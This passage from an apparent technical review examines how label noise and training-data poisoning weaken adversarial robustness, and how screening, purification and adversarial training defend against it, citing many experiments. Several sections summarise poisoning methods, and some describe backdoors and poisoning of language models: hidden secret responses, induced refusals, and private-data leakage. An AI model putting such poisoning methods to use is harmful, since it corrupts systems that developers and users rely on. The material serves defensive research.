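More data makes the problem worse here, because the number of wrong labels grows even though their rate stays the same. If the attacker can change each value by only 0.025, 100 wrong labels make 22% of the area vulnerable instead of 63%.

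### A theorem for any classifier that fits the noise

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove a general version of this argument. Their setting has two classes, and each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The classifier *f* can be of any type, as long as it fits every training label. At test time, the attacker can move an input a distance of at most ρ.

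Choose any closed and bounded region *C*, and let μ(*C*) be the share of the data that falls inside it. Let *N* be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover *C*. If the number of training examples *m* satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)\ \ge\ \tfrac14\,\mu(C)$$

Here *R*ₐ𝒹ᵥ is the share of inputs that the attacker can get the classifier to mislabel.

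Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so one mislabelled point makes every other point of its true class in that ball vulnerable. The proof leaves out balls with so little data that they may never receive a mislabelled point, and the remaining balls still contain at least half of the data it needs to cover. With enough training examples, every remaining ball almost certainly contains a wrong label. Counting only the more common class loses another factor of two, so the bound is a quarter of μ(*C*).

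*How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) proved an earlier version of the theorem that required the data to be concentrated in balls that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal doubt that real image sets meet that condition, and their theorem does not require it.

This generality makes the bound very cautious. In the two-dimensional example, *N* is 400, and the theorem requires about 3.1 million training points to guarantee, with 95% probability, that a quarter of the inputs are in danger. The simple count gave 63% with 10,000 points.

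The number of training images required is far larger than any real dataset, because the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training images at ρ = 0.2. They also show that no one can improve the bound much without further assumptions. On a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy examples and remain robust, because the examples are so far apart that hardly any test point lies near a mislabelled example.

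### Why real networks suffer sooner

Real networks become fragile with far fewer examples than the theorem requires. Sanyal and colleagues trained several networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after giving random labels to varying shares of the data. As the share grew, error under a PGD attack rose sharply, while error on clean images rose much more slowly. Paleka and Sanyal read off the CIFAR-10 results for a DenseNet-121 that error under attack reached 80% at a test budget of about 0.004 with 10% label noise, and at about 0.001 with 70%. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, these budgets are about 1/255 and 0.25/255. As with Deferred Poisoning, the damage shows only at test budgets well below 8/255.

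The simple count could explain those two figures only if CIFAR-10 images varied in fewer than two dimensions, which is unrealistic. Paleka and Sanyal think the shape of the error regions is a more likely explanation. In their illustration, all the data lie on a line in a plane. A network can fit a mislabelled point with an error region that is tiny on the line but widens just above it, like a T. Test points stay on the line, so they rarely fall in the stem, but an attacker can push many of them up into the crossbar.

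They found a similar pattern in a small network trained on 50 points in three dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped. The points lay almost in a flat sheet. Within the sheet, circles of radius 0.04 around the mislabelled points covered only a small part of the data. But at 0.04 above or below the sheet, the network gave nearly every position the same label, so an attacker could flip almost any point by moving it off the sheet. This is suggestive, but they have no proof for neural networks and leave the claim as a conjecture.

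Another experiment by Sanyal and colleagues links the fragility more directly to memorised labels. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 noisy copies and flipped some of the labels. When the copies varied very little, the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and its error stayed low both with and without an attack. With moderate variation, it began to fit them, and error under attack rose quickly while clean error remained very low. Most successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points in the network's internal representation. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, before the network had fitted those points.

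Adversarial training resists wrong labels to some extent. On MNIST with 15% random labels, an ordinarily trained network fitted every label, whereas an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues present this as evidence that robust training avoids memorising noise. But the adversarially trained network apparently still fitted most of the wrong labels, since randomly relabelling 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images would produce about 8,100 of them.

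Sanyal and colleagues found, however, that removing wrong labels was not enough to make an ordinary network robust. They suspect that the way networks represent images also makes them fragile.

### Later results for regression and linear models

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) find a similar harm in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. They prove that any method that fits noisy values exactly has a higher error under attack than the best methods that smooth out the noise, even when its ordinary error shrinks at the best possible rate. With *n* training points in *d* dimensions and an attack of size *r*, the extra error stops shrinking once *nrᵈ*, roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach, is about 1. Beyond that, more data can increase the extra error. A method that can miss each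 noisy value by a margin of order √log *n* avoids it.

In one of their simulations, with 80 training points, a smoothing method had a squared error of 0.072 and one that fit the training data exactly had 0.093. When an attacker could move the input by 0.05, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827.

For linear models, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also finds that fitting noise can make error under attack very large, even if the true function is robust. But *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Chen and others that adversarially trained linear classifiers can come close to the lowest possible error on both clean and attacked inputs when the attack is moderate. Their result is compatible with Paleka and Sanyal's theorem, which applies only when there are enough training examples to put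 a wrong label in every well-filled ball.

### Random noise and the worst possible poisoning

An attacker who chooses where to put wrong labels can do more harm than the same number of randomly placed ones. In the two-dimensional example, with a test budget of 0.05, 100 wrong labels endanger the whole square if they lie on a regular grid and 63% of it if they are placed at random. But doubling the budget to 0.1 raises the share endangered by random labels to about 98%.

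Paleka and Sanyal prove that this holds in general, up to a factor of two:

$$R^{\text{random}}_{2\rho}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,R^{\text{poison}}_{\rho}$$

The right-hand side uses the largest share of inputs an attacker can endanger by placing a fixed number of wrong labels anywhere in the data. The left-hand side is the share endangered by random noise at the same rate, with twice the test budget. Both sides count only inputs close to a mislabelled point.

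Random noise also requires a larger training set, by a factor that grows with log *m*. For the example with 10,000 points, the formal condition requires about 152,000 points at 95% confidence. At the same 1% rate, about 1,520 of them would have random wrong labels, compared with the attacker's 100.

Paleka and Sanyal therefore describe uniform noise as almost as harmful as poisoning, which is reasonable in few dimensions. Doubling the test budget is a much bigger concession for images, because it multiplies the area around a point by 4 in two dimensions but the volume around a CIFAR-10 image by 2³⁰⁷². The theorem also compares only the harm guaranteed for any classifier that fits the labels, and random and chosen errors might affect a real network quite differently.

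### Why human mistakes do less harm

People don't mislabel images at random. They tend to get unusual or unclear ones wrong, and such images have few close neighbours to endanger.

In a simple model from Paleka and Sanyal, half of the data fall into a few dense groups and half into many sparse ones. With 10 dense groups and 1,000 sparse ones, each dense group holds 5% of the data and each sparse one holds 0.05%. If the attacker can't move an input from one group to another, a wrong label endangers at most the data in its own group. Noise confined to the sparse groups can therefore be nearly harmless, even at the same overall rate as more harmful noise in the dense groups.

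To test this on real mistakes, they used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each image labelled by majority vote among three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong for CIFAR-10 and about 40% for CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-34 networks to fit every label, then repeated the training with uniformly random errors at the same rates and with the original labels. On both datasets, the networks trained on random errors were less robust to PGD than those trained on human errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

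The images people had mislabelled were also less typical. They had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of the training set.

### Low-quality examples with correct labels

Some correctly labelled images may also be bad for robustness. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, score each training image by its learning stability:

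$$s(x)=\frac{\text{number of passes in which the network labels the attacked image correctly}}{\text{total number of passes}}$$

Dong and colleagues scored each CIFAR-10 image by the fraction of passes through the data in which the network classified it correctly under attack. An image that the network gets right in 40 of 160 passes scores 0.25. They then ranked the images by score, averaging the ranks over ten training runs, and found similar rankings for different architectures and training methods. The lowest-ranked images often look ambiguous to people, but after inspecting samples the researchers concluded that they are not simply mislabelled.

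Dong and colleagues then removed the lowest-ranked images and trained new networks adversarially. Removing up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet lowered robust accuracy by less than one point, whereas removing random images lowered it rapidly. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the lowest-ranked 20% removed, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

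| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 83.92% → 82.26% | 48.12% → 48.24% |
| PGD | 12/255 | 76.08% → 77.85% | 48.95% → 49.22% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 81.73% → 78.16% | 48.18% → 49.35% |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 76.56% → 73.53% | 45.40% → 46.85% |

The gains are small, partly because these figures come from the best point in training. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks and then declines, a pattern called robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues found that this decline disappeared after they removed about 30% of CIFAR-10 for PGD training, or 50% for TRADES. A developer who trains to the end without checking for the peak would therefore lose more robust accuracy to low-quality data than the table shows.

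Low-quality data can also distort the measurement of robustness. Networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 scored about two points higher under PGD than networks trained without the lowest-ranked 20%, but they had no such advantage under AutoAttack. A developer who tested only with PGD could wrongly conclude that the poor examples had helped.

Dong and colleagues warn against using removal to improve robustness. It usually lowers clean accuracy, because ordinary training benefits from hard examples. The gain in robust accuracy also shrinks as networks get larger, and removal did harm for a large WideResNet.

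Lee, Lee and colleagues largely confirm these findings in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026). They measured an image's difficulty by how often a network misclassified it during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

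The hard images were useful for ordinary training but almost useless for adversarial training. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, about the same as training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% after training on the easiest. Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can only memorise the hard images. Networks reached up to 100% accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when trained on them and 0% when those images were left out.

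They also agree that simply removing images is a poor remedy. Robust accuracy rose until they had removed about 20% of the images, then fell, and the best cut-off changed with the training budget. They prefer to keep the hard images and soften their labels, so that the network is less likely to memorise them.

### What a label-flipping attacker can achieve

Sanyal and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately add label noise to make a model easier to attack without hurting its test accuracy. The attacker would not need a model to craft the poison and would leave no pattern in the pixels. Random label flips probably do real damage to the robustness of an ordinarily trained network, but only at test-time perturbation budgets small enough for the network to have some robustness left. Clean accuracy also falls somewhat as the noise increases.

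How much wrong labels harm robustness depends on which images have them. Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and trained a network adversarially, and robust accuracy hardly changed. When they did the same to the 5,000 easiest images, robust accuracy declined steadily during training. An attacker would therefore do more harm by mislabelling typical images, as Paleka and Sanyal's model also suggests. But a reviewer would notice a clear picture of a ship labelled "frog" much more easily than a wrong label on a blurred picture.

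Adding ambiguous examples with correct labels looks like a weak attack. Removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.6 points in these experiments, so adding a similar number of equally poor images would probably lower it by about as much. Hypocritical perturbations lowered it by 11.6 points. An attacker might do more damage with images chosen to be worse than those already in CIFAR-10, but none of these experiments tested that.

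A defender often can't tell whether a wrong label is sabotage or carelessness, but the harm is the same either way, and so is the repair. The pattern of errors may still help identify the cause. Human mistakes tend to fall on unusual images, so many wrong labels on clear, typical ones would be a reason to distrust the source, although a software fault that shuffled the labels would look the same. Discarding everything that is hard for a network to classify is not a safe way to deal with either sabotage or carelessness. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fail on rare but correctly labelled images as well as on mislabelled ones. A filter based on difficulty would therefore remove both, and an attacker's wrong labels might be only a small part of what it removed.

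## Can screening the training set remove the poison, and how much must it catch?

Screening means inspecting a training set before use to find manipulated examples and delete or repair them. No screen catches everything, so its value depends on how much harm the remaining poison does. In experiments so far, a modest share of clean images cancels much of the damage from robustness poisons. But deleting the poisoned images can make a network less robust, because it leaves too few images to train on.

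### How much poison the attacks need

Tao and colleagues mixed clean CIFAR-10 images with hypocritical ones, which carry small changes that make them easier to classify. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* describes a similar experiment with ADVIN, whose poison budget is four times larger. Both groups adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each mixture and, for comparison, on its clean part alone. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

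| Poison fraction | Hypocritical: clean part alone | Hypocritical: mixture | ADVIN: clean part alone | ADVIN: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.63% | – | 51.71% | – |
| 20% | 49.78% | 50.56% | 49.51% | 51.64% |
| 40% | 47.17% | 49.20% | 46.67% | 48.68% |
| 60% | 44.95% | 46.98% | 42.64% | 44.47% |
| 80% | 37.99% | 43.66% | 35.15% | 37.92% |
| 90% | 30.65% | 41.51% | – | – |
| 100% | – | 37.61% | – | 0.57% |

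At every poison fraction, training on the whole mixture gave a more robust network than training on its clean images alone. With 80% hypocritical poison, a perfect screen that deleted every poisoned image would have lowered robust accuracy from 43.66% to 37.99%, since only 10,000 images would remain. Replacing the poisoned images with clean ones would have raised it to 50.63%. The poisoned images are less useful than clean ones, but they contain enough ordinary content to improve robustness when added to the clean images.

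A developer therefore needs either clean replacements or a way to repair the poisoned images that screening finds. When the whole set was poisoned, replacing one fifth of it with clean images restored 37 of the 51 points of robust accuracy that ADVIN had removed, but only 6 of the 13 that hypocritical poison had removed. With 20% of the images still poisoned, robust accuracy was within 0.1 points of the clean figure for both attacks, so replacing the last fifth hardly matters.

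An imperfect screen also throws away clean images. Suppose a share π of the set is poisoned, and the screen deletes a share *r* of the poisoned images and a share *f* of the clean ones. The poison fraction that remains is

$$\pi'=\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If 80% of a 50,000-image training set is poisoned, a screen that deletes 90% of the poison and 5% of the clean images leaves 4,000 poisoned images and 9,500 clean ones. This lowers the poisoned fraction to about 30%. But even if all 13,500 remaining images were clean, Tao and colleagues' figures for 10,000 and 20,000 clean images suggest a robust accuracy of about 41%, lower than the 43.66% from training on the full set with the poison left in.

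These mixtures used randomly chosen clean images. A real screen would tend to miss the poisoned images that look most normal, and nobody has measured whether those do more or less harm than average.

Deferred Poisoning, which makes ordinarily trained networks more fragile, has mixed effects when only a small fraction of the training set is poisoned. He et al. poisoned part of CIFAR-10 and used two attacks, DeepFool and FGSM, to measure the smallest image change that fooled a VGG16 network. At 20% poison, that change fell from 1.19% to 1.03% under DeepFool but rose from 1.86% to 2.53% under FGSM. At 40%, the network was clearly more fragile, with the change down to 0.73% under DeepFool and 1.35% under FGSM.

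Partial poisoning may even suit this attacker better than full poisoning. Poisoning the whole set lowered the network's clean accuracy by 14 points, while poisoning 60% of it lowered accuracy by 3 points but still caused 62% of the drop in DeepFool's figure seen with full poisoning. He and colleagues did not train a network on the clean part alone, so some of the added fragility may come from having fewer clean images.

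### A poison designed for mixtures

Attackers usually compute their poison as if the victim will train on nothing else. Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, instead designed an accuracy poison for a victim who also has clean data. They train two networks side by side. One learns from clean images together with the attacker's images under random wrong labels, so it turns out badly. This is the "destination" network. The other learns from clean images together with the poisoned images under their correct labels. After each training step, the attacker adjusts the poison to reduce the distance between the two sets of weights:

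$$d=\frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_{t}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the size of the destination network's latest step, which keeps the measure useful late in training, when the weights barely move. The attacker can use clean images similar to the victim's and doesn't need the victim's own.

The next table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. Without poison it was 94.2%.

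| Poison budget | 20% poison | 40% poison | 60% poison | 80% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

The attack needs to poison about 40% of the training set, with a budget three times the usual one. Seven older accuracy poisons, almost all with the same large budget, left at least 86.4% clean accuracy even when 80% of the training set was poisoned. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yu and Sakuma's poison lowered accuracy from 62.1% to 50.6% when 40% of the training set was poisoned.

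Deleting this poison would improve accuracy. When the attacker knew the victim's clean images and poisoned the other 80% of CIFAR-10, the network reached 57.8% accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained a network on a clean fifth of the same dataset and reached 84.30%, although the two papers' training settings differ. Still, the damage is moderate for the amount of data poisoned. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that attackers have struggled to lower accuracy by more than the share of the data they alter, and in Yu and Sakuma's experiment 40% poison lowered it by about 22 points.

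Yu and Sakuma did not measure robust accuracy. An attacker could perhaps adapt their method by steering training toward a fragile network instead of an inaccurate one. No one appears to have tried this, but if it worked, the reassuring figures for mixed data would no longer hold.

### Rejecting data that lower accuracy

An old and intuitive screen is "reject on negative impact" (RONI), which Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) list among the standard defences in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*. The developer trains one model with a batch of data and one without it, and discards the batch if it lowers accuracy on trusted images.

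Yu and Sakuma tested a way to screen whole data sources. The developer trains a separate model on each source and rejects any source whose model does badly on clean test images. This identified the poisoned sources 100% of the time, because a model trained only on their poison reached about 19% accuracy on clean images. The method requires one extra training run per source.

Retraining the model to test each example separately would take far too long, so developers estimate each example's influence instead. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for models that summarise text. When 10% of the data was poisoned, its method detected 90.4% of the poisoned examples, averaged over nine models and six datasets. It detected 73.8% when the attacker spread the poison evenly across the range of influence scores.

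Neither test involved a robustness poison, and hypocritical poison would probably pass a screen based on accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' mixing experiment, adding 40,000 hypocritical images to 10,000 clean ones raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 70.99% to 88.30%, while adding 40,000 clean images raised it only to 82.17%. The screen would therefore rank the poisoned batch above a clean batch of the same size.

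One repair is to score each batch by robust accuracy on trusted images and compare its gain with the gain from the same number of clean images. This is an inference from the published figures, not a tested defence. The comparison is needed because the same 40,000 hypocritical images also raised *robust* accuracy, from 37.99% to 43.66%, so a screen that checked only for an improvement would keep them. The same number of clean images would have raised robust accuracy to 50.63%.

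Size also matters when screening whole sources. A network trained on 50,000 hypocritical images had 37.61% robust accuracy, and one trained on 10,000 clean images had 37.99%. A developer who ranked sources by robust accuracy alone could not tell a large poisoned source from a small clean one. Each comparison would also require a compute-intensive round of adversarial training.

Checking each source with an *ordinarily* trained network might work better. Hypocritical poison lowers such a network's clean accuracy by 18 points, so a source-by-source test like Yu and Sakuma's would probably flag it.

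### Looking for outliers

Other screens flag examples that seem out of place. In deep k-NN, a typical one, the developer runs every training image through a network, records the network's internal description of it, and finds the *k* images with the most similar descriptions. If most of these neighbours have a different label, the developer removes the image.

In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) tested a deep k-NN filter with *k* = 500 on CIFAR-10 with about 500 poisoned images. Against the Bullseye Polytope attack, the filter removed 431 poisoned images and 63 clean ones. Against Witches' Brew, it removed 31 poisoned images and 464 clean ones.

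The difference makes sense given how the attacks work. Both try to make the model mislabel one chosen test image. Bullseye Polytope moves the poisoned images close to that test image in the network's internal representation, where their neighbours have a different label. Witches' Brew shapes the poison's effect on the training gradient, which doesn't require the poisoned images to be near images with a different label.

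The screen caught most of Bullseye Polytope's poison, but the attack still succeeded in 25% of trials. Witches' Brew succeeded in only 3%, although the screen left nearly all its poison in place. Clean accuracy in the Witches' Brew test was 86.3%, about six points below the undefended network's. Removing 1% of the images is far too small a change to explain that drop, so something else about the training run probably weakened the attack.

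Robustness poisons pose a more basic problem for these screens, which look for images that differ from a normal majority. Most robustness attacks poison the majority or the whole set. If 80% of the images are poisoned, the clean ones might be the outliers. The labels of hypocritical images should also match their neighbours' labels better than those of clean images do, because the attacker has made the images more typical of their class. Both points are inferences, since no one seems to have published a test of deep k-NN on these poisons.

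A developer who has a trusted reference can avoid depending on the majority. Mohus and colleagues describe a deliberately simple detector that compares a dataset's statistics with those of a clean copy. Tracking the distribution of each of *M* features over *N* examples takes computation proportional to *NM*. This misses a poison that changes only how pairs of features occur together, and checking every pair takes computation proportional to *NM*². In the toy model of strong and weak features, hypocritical poison triples each weak feature's mean, so checking features individually would reveal it immediately. Real images come with no list of features to check, and the developer would also have to know the clean values.

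*SAGE* (2026) uses a small set of examples that people have verified, some clean and some poisoned. A detector trained on only a few dozen examples would quickly overfit, so the method judges the other examples by their similarity to the verified ones. The verified poison shows which region the attack has targeted. The paper tests the method on three targeted clean-label attacks. Finding the first poisoned examples may be the hard part, since according to the paper, professional inspectors struggle to recognise more than 86% of poisons that alter features.

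*TraceGuard* (2026) does not need examples known to be poisoned or an estimate of the poison fraction. It screens data that combine text with other media. It ranks the examples by several features, computed with fixed pretrained networks, and flags those near the top of several rankings. Poison optimised to look normal on one feature may still stand out on the others. The method assumes that a small set of poisoned examples must influence the model strongly to have any effect. Hypocritical poison instead exerts a weak influence through a great many images.

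### Looking for data that are too easy

Some poisons make the training set easier to fit than clean data, so an unusually low training loss can be a sign of poisoning. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* found that ordinary training had a much lower loss on images with error-minimising noise than on clean images. Adversarial training also had a lower loss on ADVIN's poisoned images than on clean ones, so this sign applies to at least one poison aimed at robustness.

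A related check is how well a simple linear classifier can separate the classes. In the toy model, the best linear classifier's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the score, is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}$$

where μᵢ is the mean of feature *i* in the direction of the label. The value is 6 on clean data and 16 on hypocritical data. Accuracy would not show the difference, because the classifier is almost perfect in both cases, but the loss would. The opposite poison, which moves every feature against the label, gives 5.7 and would pass unnoticed.

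To use this check, a developer has to know how easy the clean data would have been to classify, which is simple for CIFAR-10 but hard for a new private collection. Data can also be easy without being poisoned. Handwritten digits are easier to classify than photographs, and near-duplicate images lower the training loss.

Many filters instead discard the examples with the *highest* loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test on a language model trained on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to make it refuse certain requests. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. If the training set included hypocritical images, such a filter would probably do worse than chance, because the attacker has lowered the loss on those images. It would tend to discard clean images and so raise the fraction that is poisoned.

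### Sifting out a clean subset

Many defences start from a small set of images known to be clean. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) presents Meta-Sift, which extracts such a set from possibly poisoned data. It assumes that a model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned examples, however the attacker made them. It therefore looks for a subset whose examples are consistent with one another by this measure. Meta-Sift needs two passes through the data, takes minutes, and can identify about 5% of a dataset as clean with high confidence across the attacks tested.

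Hypocritical poison violates that assumption, because the poisoned images should be unusually easy for a model trained on clean data to classify. Meta-Sift might therefore choose them for its trusted subset, and any defence that relied on that subset would start with poisoned data. Nobody appears to have tested this either, and Meta-Sift's designers left open whether an attacker could get poisoned examples past the method.

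A clean 5% of CIFAR-10 is only 2,500 images. Tao and colleagues' network reached just 30.65% robust accuracy when trained on 5,000 clean images, so a sifted subset is useful for checking other data but too small to replace it.

### Purifying the images

Purification keeps every image, so it avoids the main drawback of deletion. The developer also doesn't need to know which images are poisoned, so purification can work even when all of them are.

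Hong and colleagues purify images with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training image to mask the attacker's faint pattern. The diffusion model then removes the noise in a single pass, and the developer trains on the result as usual. To get a mathematical guarantee, the developer repeats the procedure many times and takes a vote over the resulting classifiers' predictions. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers this way, at 15 seconds each.

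A single round is enough for practical protection against the attacks tested. The table shows results for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the architecture and altered about 1% of the images by up to 16/255. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the attack's success rate.

| Noise σ | Witches' Brew | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no purification) | 92.3% / 65.0% | 92.4% / 35.0% |
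| 0.1 | 86.5% / 9.0% | 86.1% / 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 71.9% / 3.0% | 73.0% / 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 46.0% / 9.0% | 47.0% / 9.5% |

The lightest noise setting removed most of the threat but lowered accuracy by six points. Heavier noise lowered accuracy far more, and at σ = 0.5 the attack success rates rose again, probably because such an inaccurate network mislabels many images anyway. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the loss of accuracy. With pretraining and σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 79.0% and Witches' Brew never succeeded.

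All the attacks in these tests were targeted poisons or backdoors. The closest tests on robustness poisons used much simpler filters:

- He and colleagues applied JPEG compression to images with Deferred Poisoning. DeepFool's smallest change for a VGG16 network rose from 0.32% to 0.45%, still far below the 1.19% for clean data. Converting the images to grey left it at 0.32%.
- Tao and colleagues blurred hypocritical images during adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.44% to 40.07%, which is 40% of the way back to the 46.99% for clean data.

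The blur result suggests that purification is worth testing further against hypocritical poison. A diffusion model might work better than a blur because it keeps more real detail. But hypocritical poison strengthens patterns that already occur in clean images, so a model trained to restore natural images might preserve some of those patterns. A fair experiment would also purify a clean training set for comparison, because removing faint patterns could change a network's robustness even without poison.

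### Warning signs in the trained model

If a screen misses the poison, the trained network may still show signs of it. The ADVIN experiments compared robust accuracy on the training images with that on clean test images. All the poisons here have a budget of 32/255, and the training figures are approximate.

| Training data, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, clean test images | Gap in points |
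|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 70% | 51.71% | 18 |
| adversarial poisoning | 60% | 47.89% | 12 |
| error-minimising noise | 80% | 13.34% | 67 |
| ADVIN | over 95% | 0.57% | over 94 |

A gap of 94 points on CIFAR-10 is easy to notice, but a wide gap doesn't prove that the data was poisoned. Robust overfitting also widens the gap, as it did when Wang and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet data.

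The gap can also be misleadingly small. Hypocritical perturbations narrow it when the test images carry the same poison as the training set, and Wang and colleagues found that two kinds of error-minimising noise do too. Measuring the true gap would require trusted images from another source.

The Deferred Poisoning paper argues that defenders usually notice a poisoned dataset when clean accuracy differs between training and validation, and its attack is designed to avoid that difference. Testing the model on trusted images with added noise or small adversarial changes could still expose the attack.

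The published results suggest another sign of poisoning: adversarial training gives higher clean accuracy than ordinary training. Checking for it requires trusted test images but no network trained on clean data. Ordinary training normally gives the higher clean accuracy, for example 94% against 82% on CIFAR-10. On fully hypocritical data it gives 76% against 88%, and on ADVIN's data 13% against 57%. A developer who sees such a reversal has good reason to suspect the data. Some poisons would not cause a reversal, such as EntF, which left clean accuracy at 92% after ordinary training and 76% after adversarial training. The sign would also fade as the share of clean images grew.

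Similar checks exist for text models. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* uses an influence screen to check a summarisation model's training data, and a second test to check the trained model itself. When attackers spread their poison to evade the influence screen, the second test still flagged every poisoned model, but only narrowly, with a score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5.

### Web-collected and text datasets

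No one appears to have published a test of screening against a robustness poison on a large web-collected dataset or on text. The largest image set in the robustness experiments is Tiny-ImageNet, with 100,000 training images. The evidence on larger datasets or other kinds of data comes from attacks with other aims, and the results vary widely.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless mathematics problems. The poison was meant to make a language model leak private training data. The paper tested three anomaly detectors, which flagged the strangest 2% of examples, and a language model that judged each example's quality and safety. Most configurations found none of the poison.

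Screening worked much better in *Winter Soldier* (2025), which hides a secret response in a language model by poisoning its pretraining text. An off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality. But the researchers had not tried to disguise the texts, and they expect that later versions could be harder to spot.

For malware detectors, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) found that existing defences gave only limited protection. Most of them rely on poisoned samples forming a separate, abnormal group, but the poisoned files were valid programs that looked much like normal ones to the detectors. Clean-label image poisons also resemble normal samples. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) reviews filters for the large datasets behind general-purpose models, including De-Pois, which is meant for targeted poisons and flipped labels,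 among others, and PatchSearch, which looks for visible patches.

The size of web datasets may protect them from the known robustness poisons better than any screen does. *SAGE* cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned web images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. If robustness poisons need around 40% of the data, as the small-scale experiments suggest, the attacker would have to alter about 160 million images.

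That reasoning assumes that the fraction of poisoned examples matters, not their number. For some attacks on language models, the number seems to matter more: Mohus and colleagues cite a finding that about 250 documents can be enough to manipulate a model, whatever the size of its training set. Robustness poisons probably behave differently, because clean images diluted them so strongly in the mixing experiments, but those experiments all used the same 50,000 images. An organisation that releases its own dataset can avoid dilution by poisoning every image before anyone else sees the data.

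## Can a change in training protect a model when poison gets through?

If a developer can't find the poison, or if every image in the dataset carries it, changing how the network trains may still help. The best-studied change is adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, it restored nearly all the robustness that hypocritical perturbations had removed. However, it lowers accuracy on clean images, even if the training data turn out not to be poisoned.

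### Why twice the budget is enough

Tao and colleagues (2022) prove that a training budget of 2ε covers any poison of size ε when the test budget is also ε. If ε is 8/255 and the poison raises a pixel from 120 to 128, a test-time attacker can change the original pixel to any value from 112 to 128. Training on the poisoned pixel at 8/255 covers only 120 to 136, so it misses 112 to 119. Training at 16/255 covers 112 to 144, which includes the attacker's full range.

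For a whole image, let *p* be the poison added to a clean image *x*, and let δ be a test-time change to the clean image, with neither larger than ε. Then

$$x+\delta=(x+p)+(\delta-p),\qquad \|\delta-p\|\le\|\delta\|+\|p\|\le 2\varepsilon$$

Every attacked version of the clean image is therefore within 2ε of the poisoned image. The highest loss within that distance is at least as high as the loss on any of those versions:

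$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le 2\varepsilon}L(f(x+p+\xi),y)\ \ge\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

Summing over the training set gives Theorem 4 of the paper, whose left-hand side is an upper bound on the loss the developer cares about. Adversarial training at 2ε lowers that bound. Tao and colleagues used the same reasoning in their 2021 theorem about clean accuracy, but there the training budget only has to undo the poison, so ε is enough.

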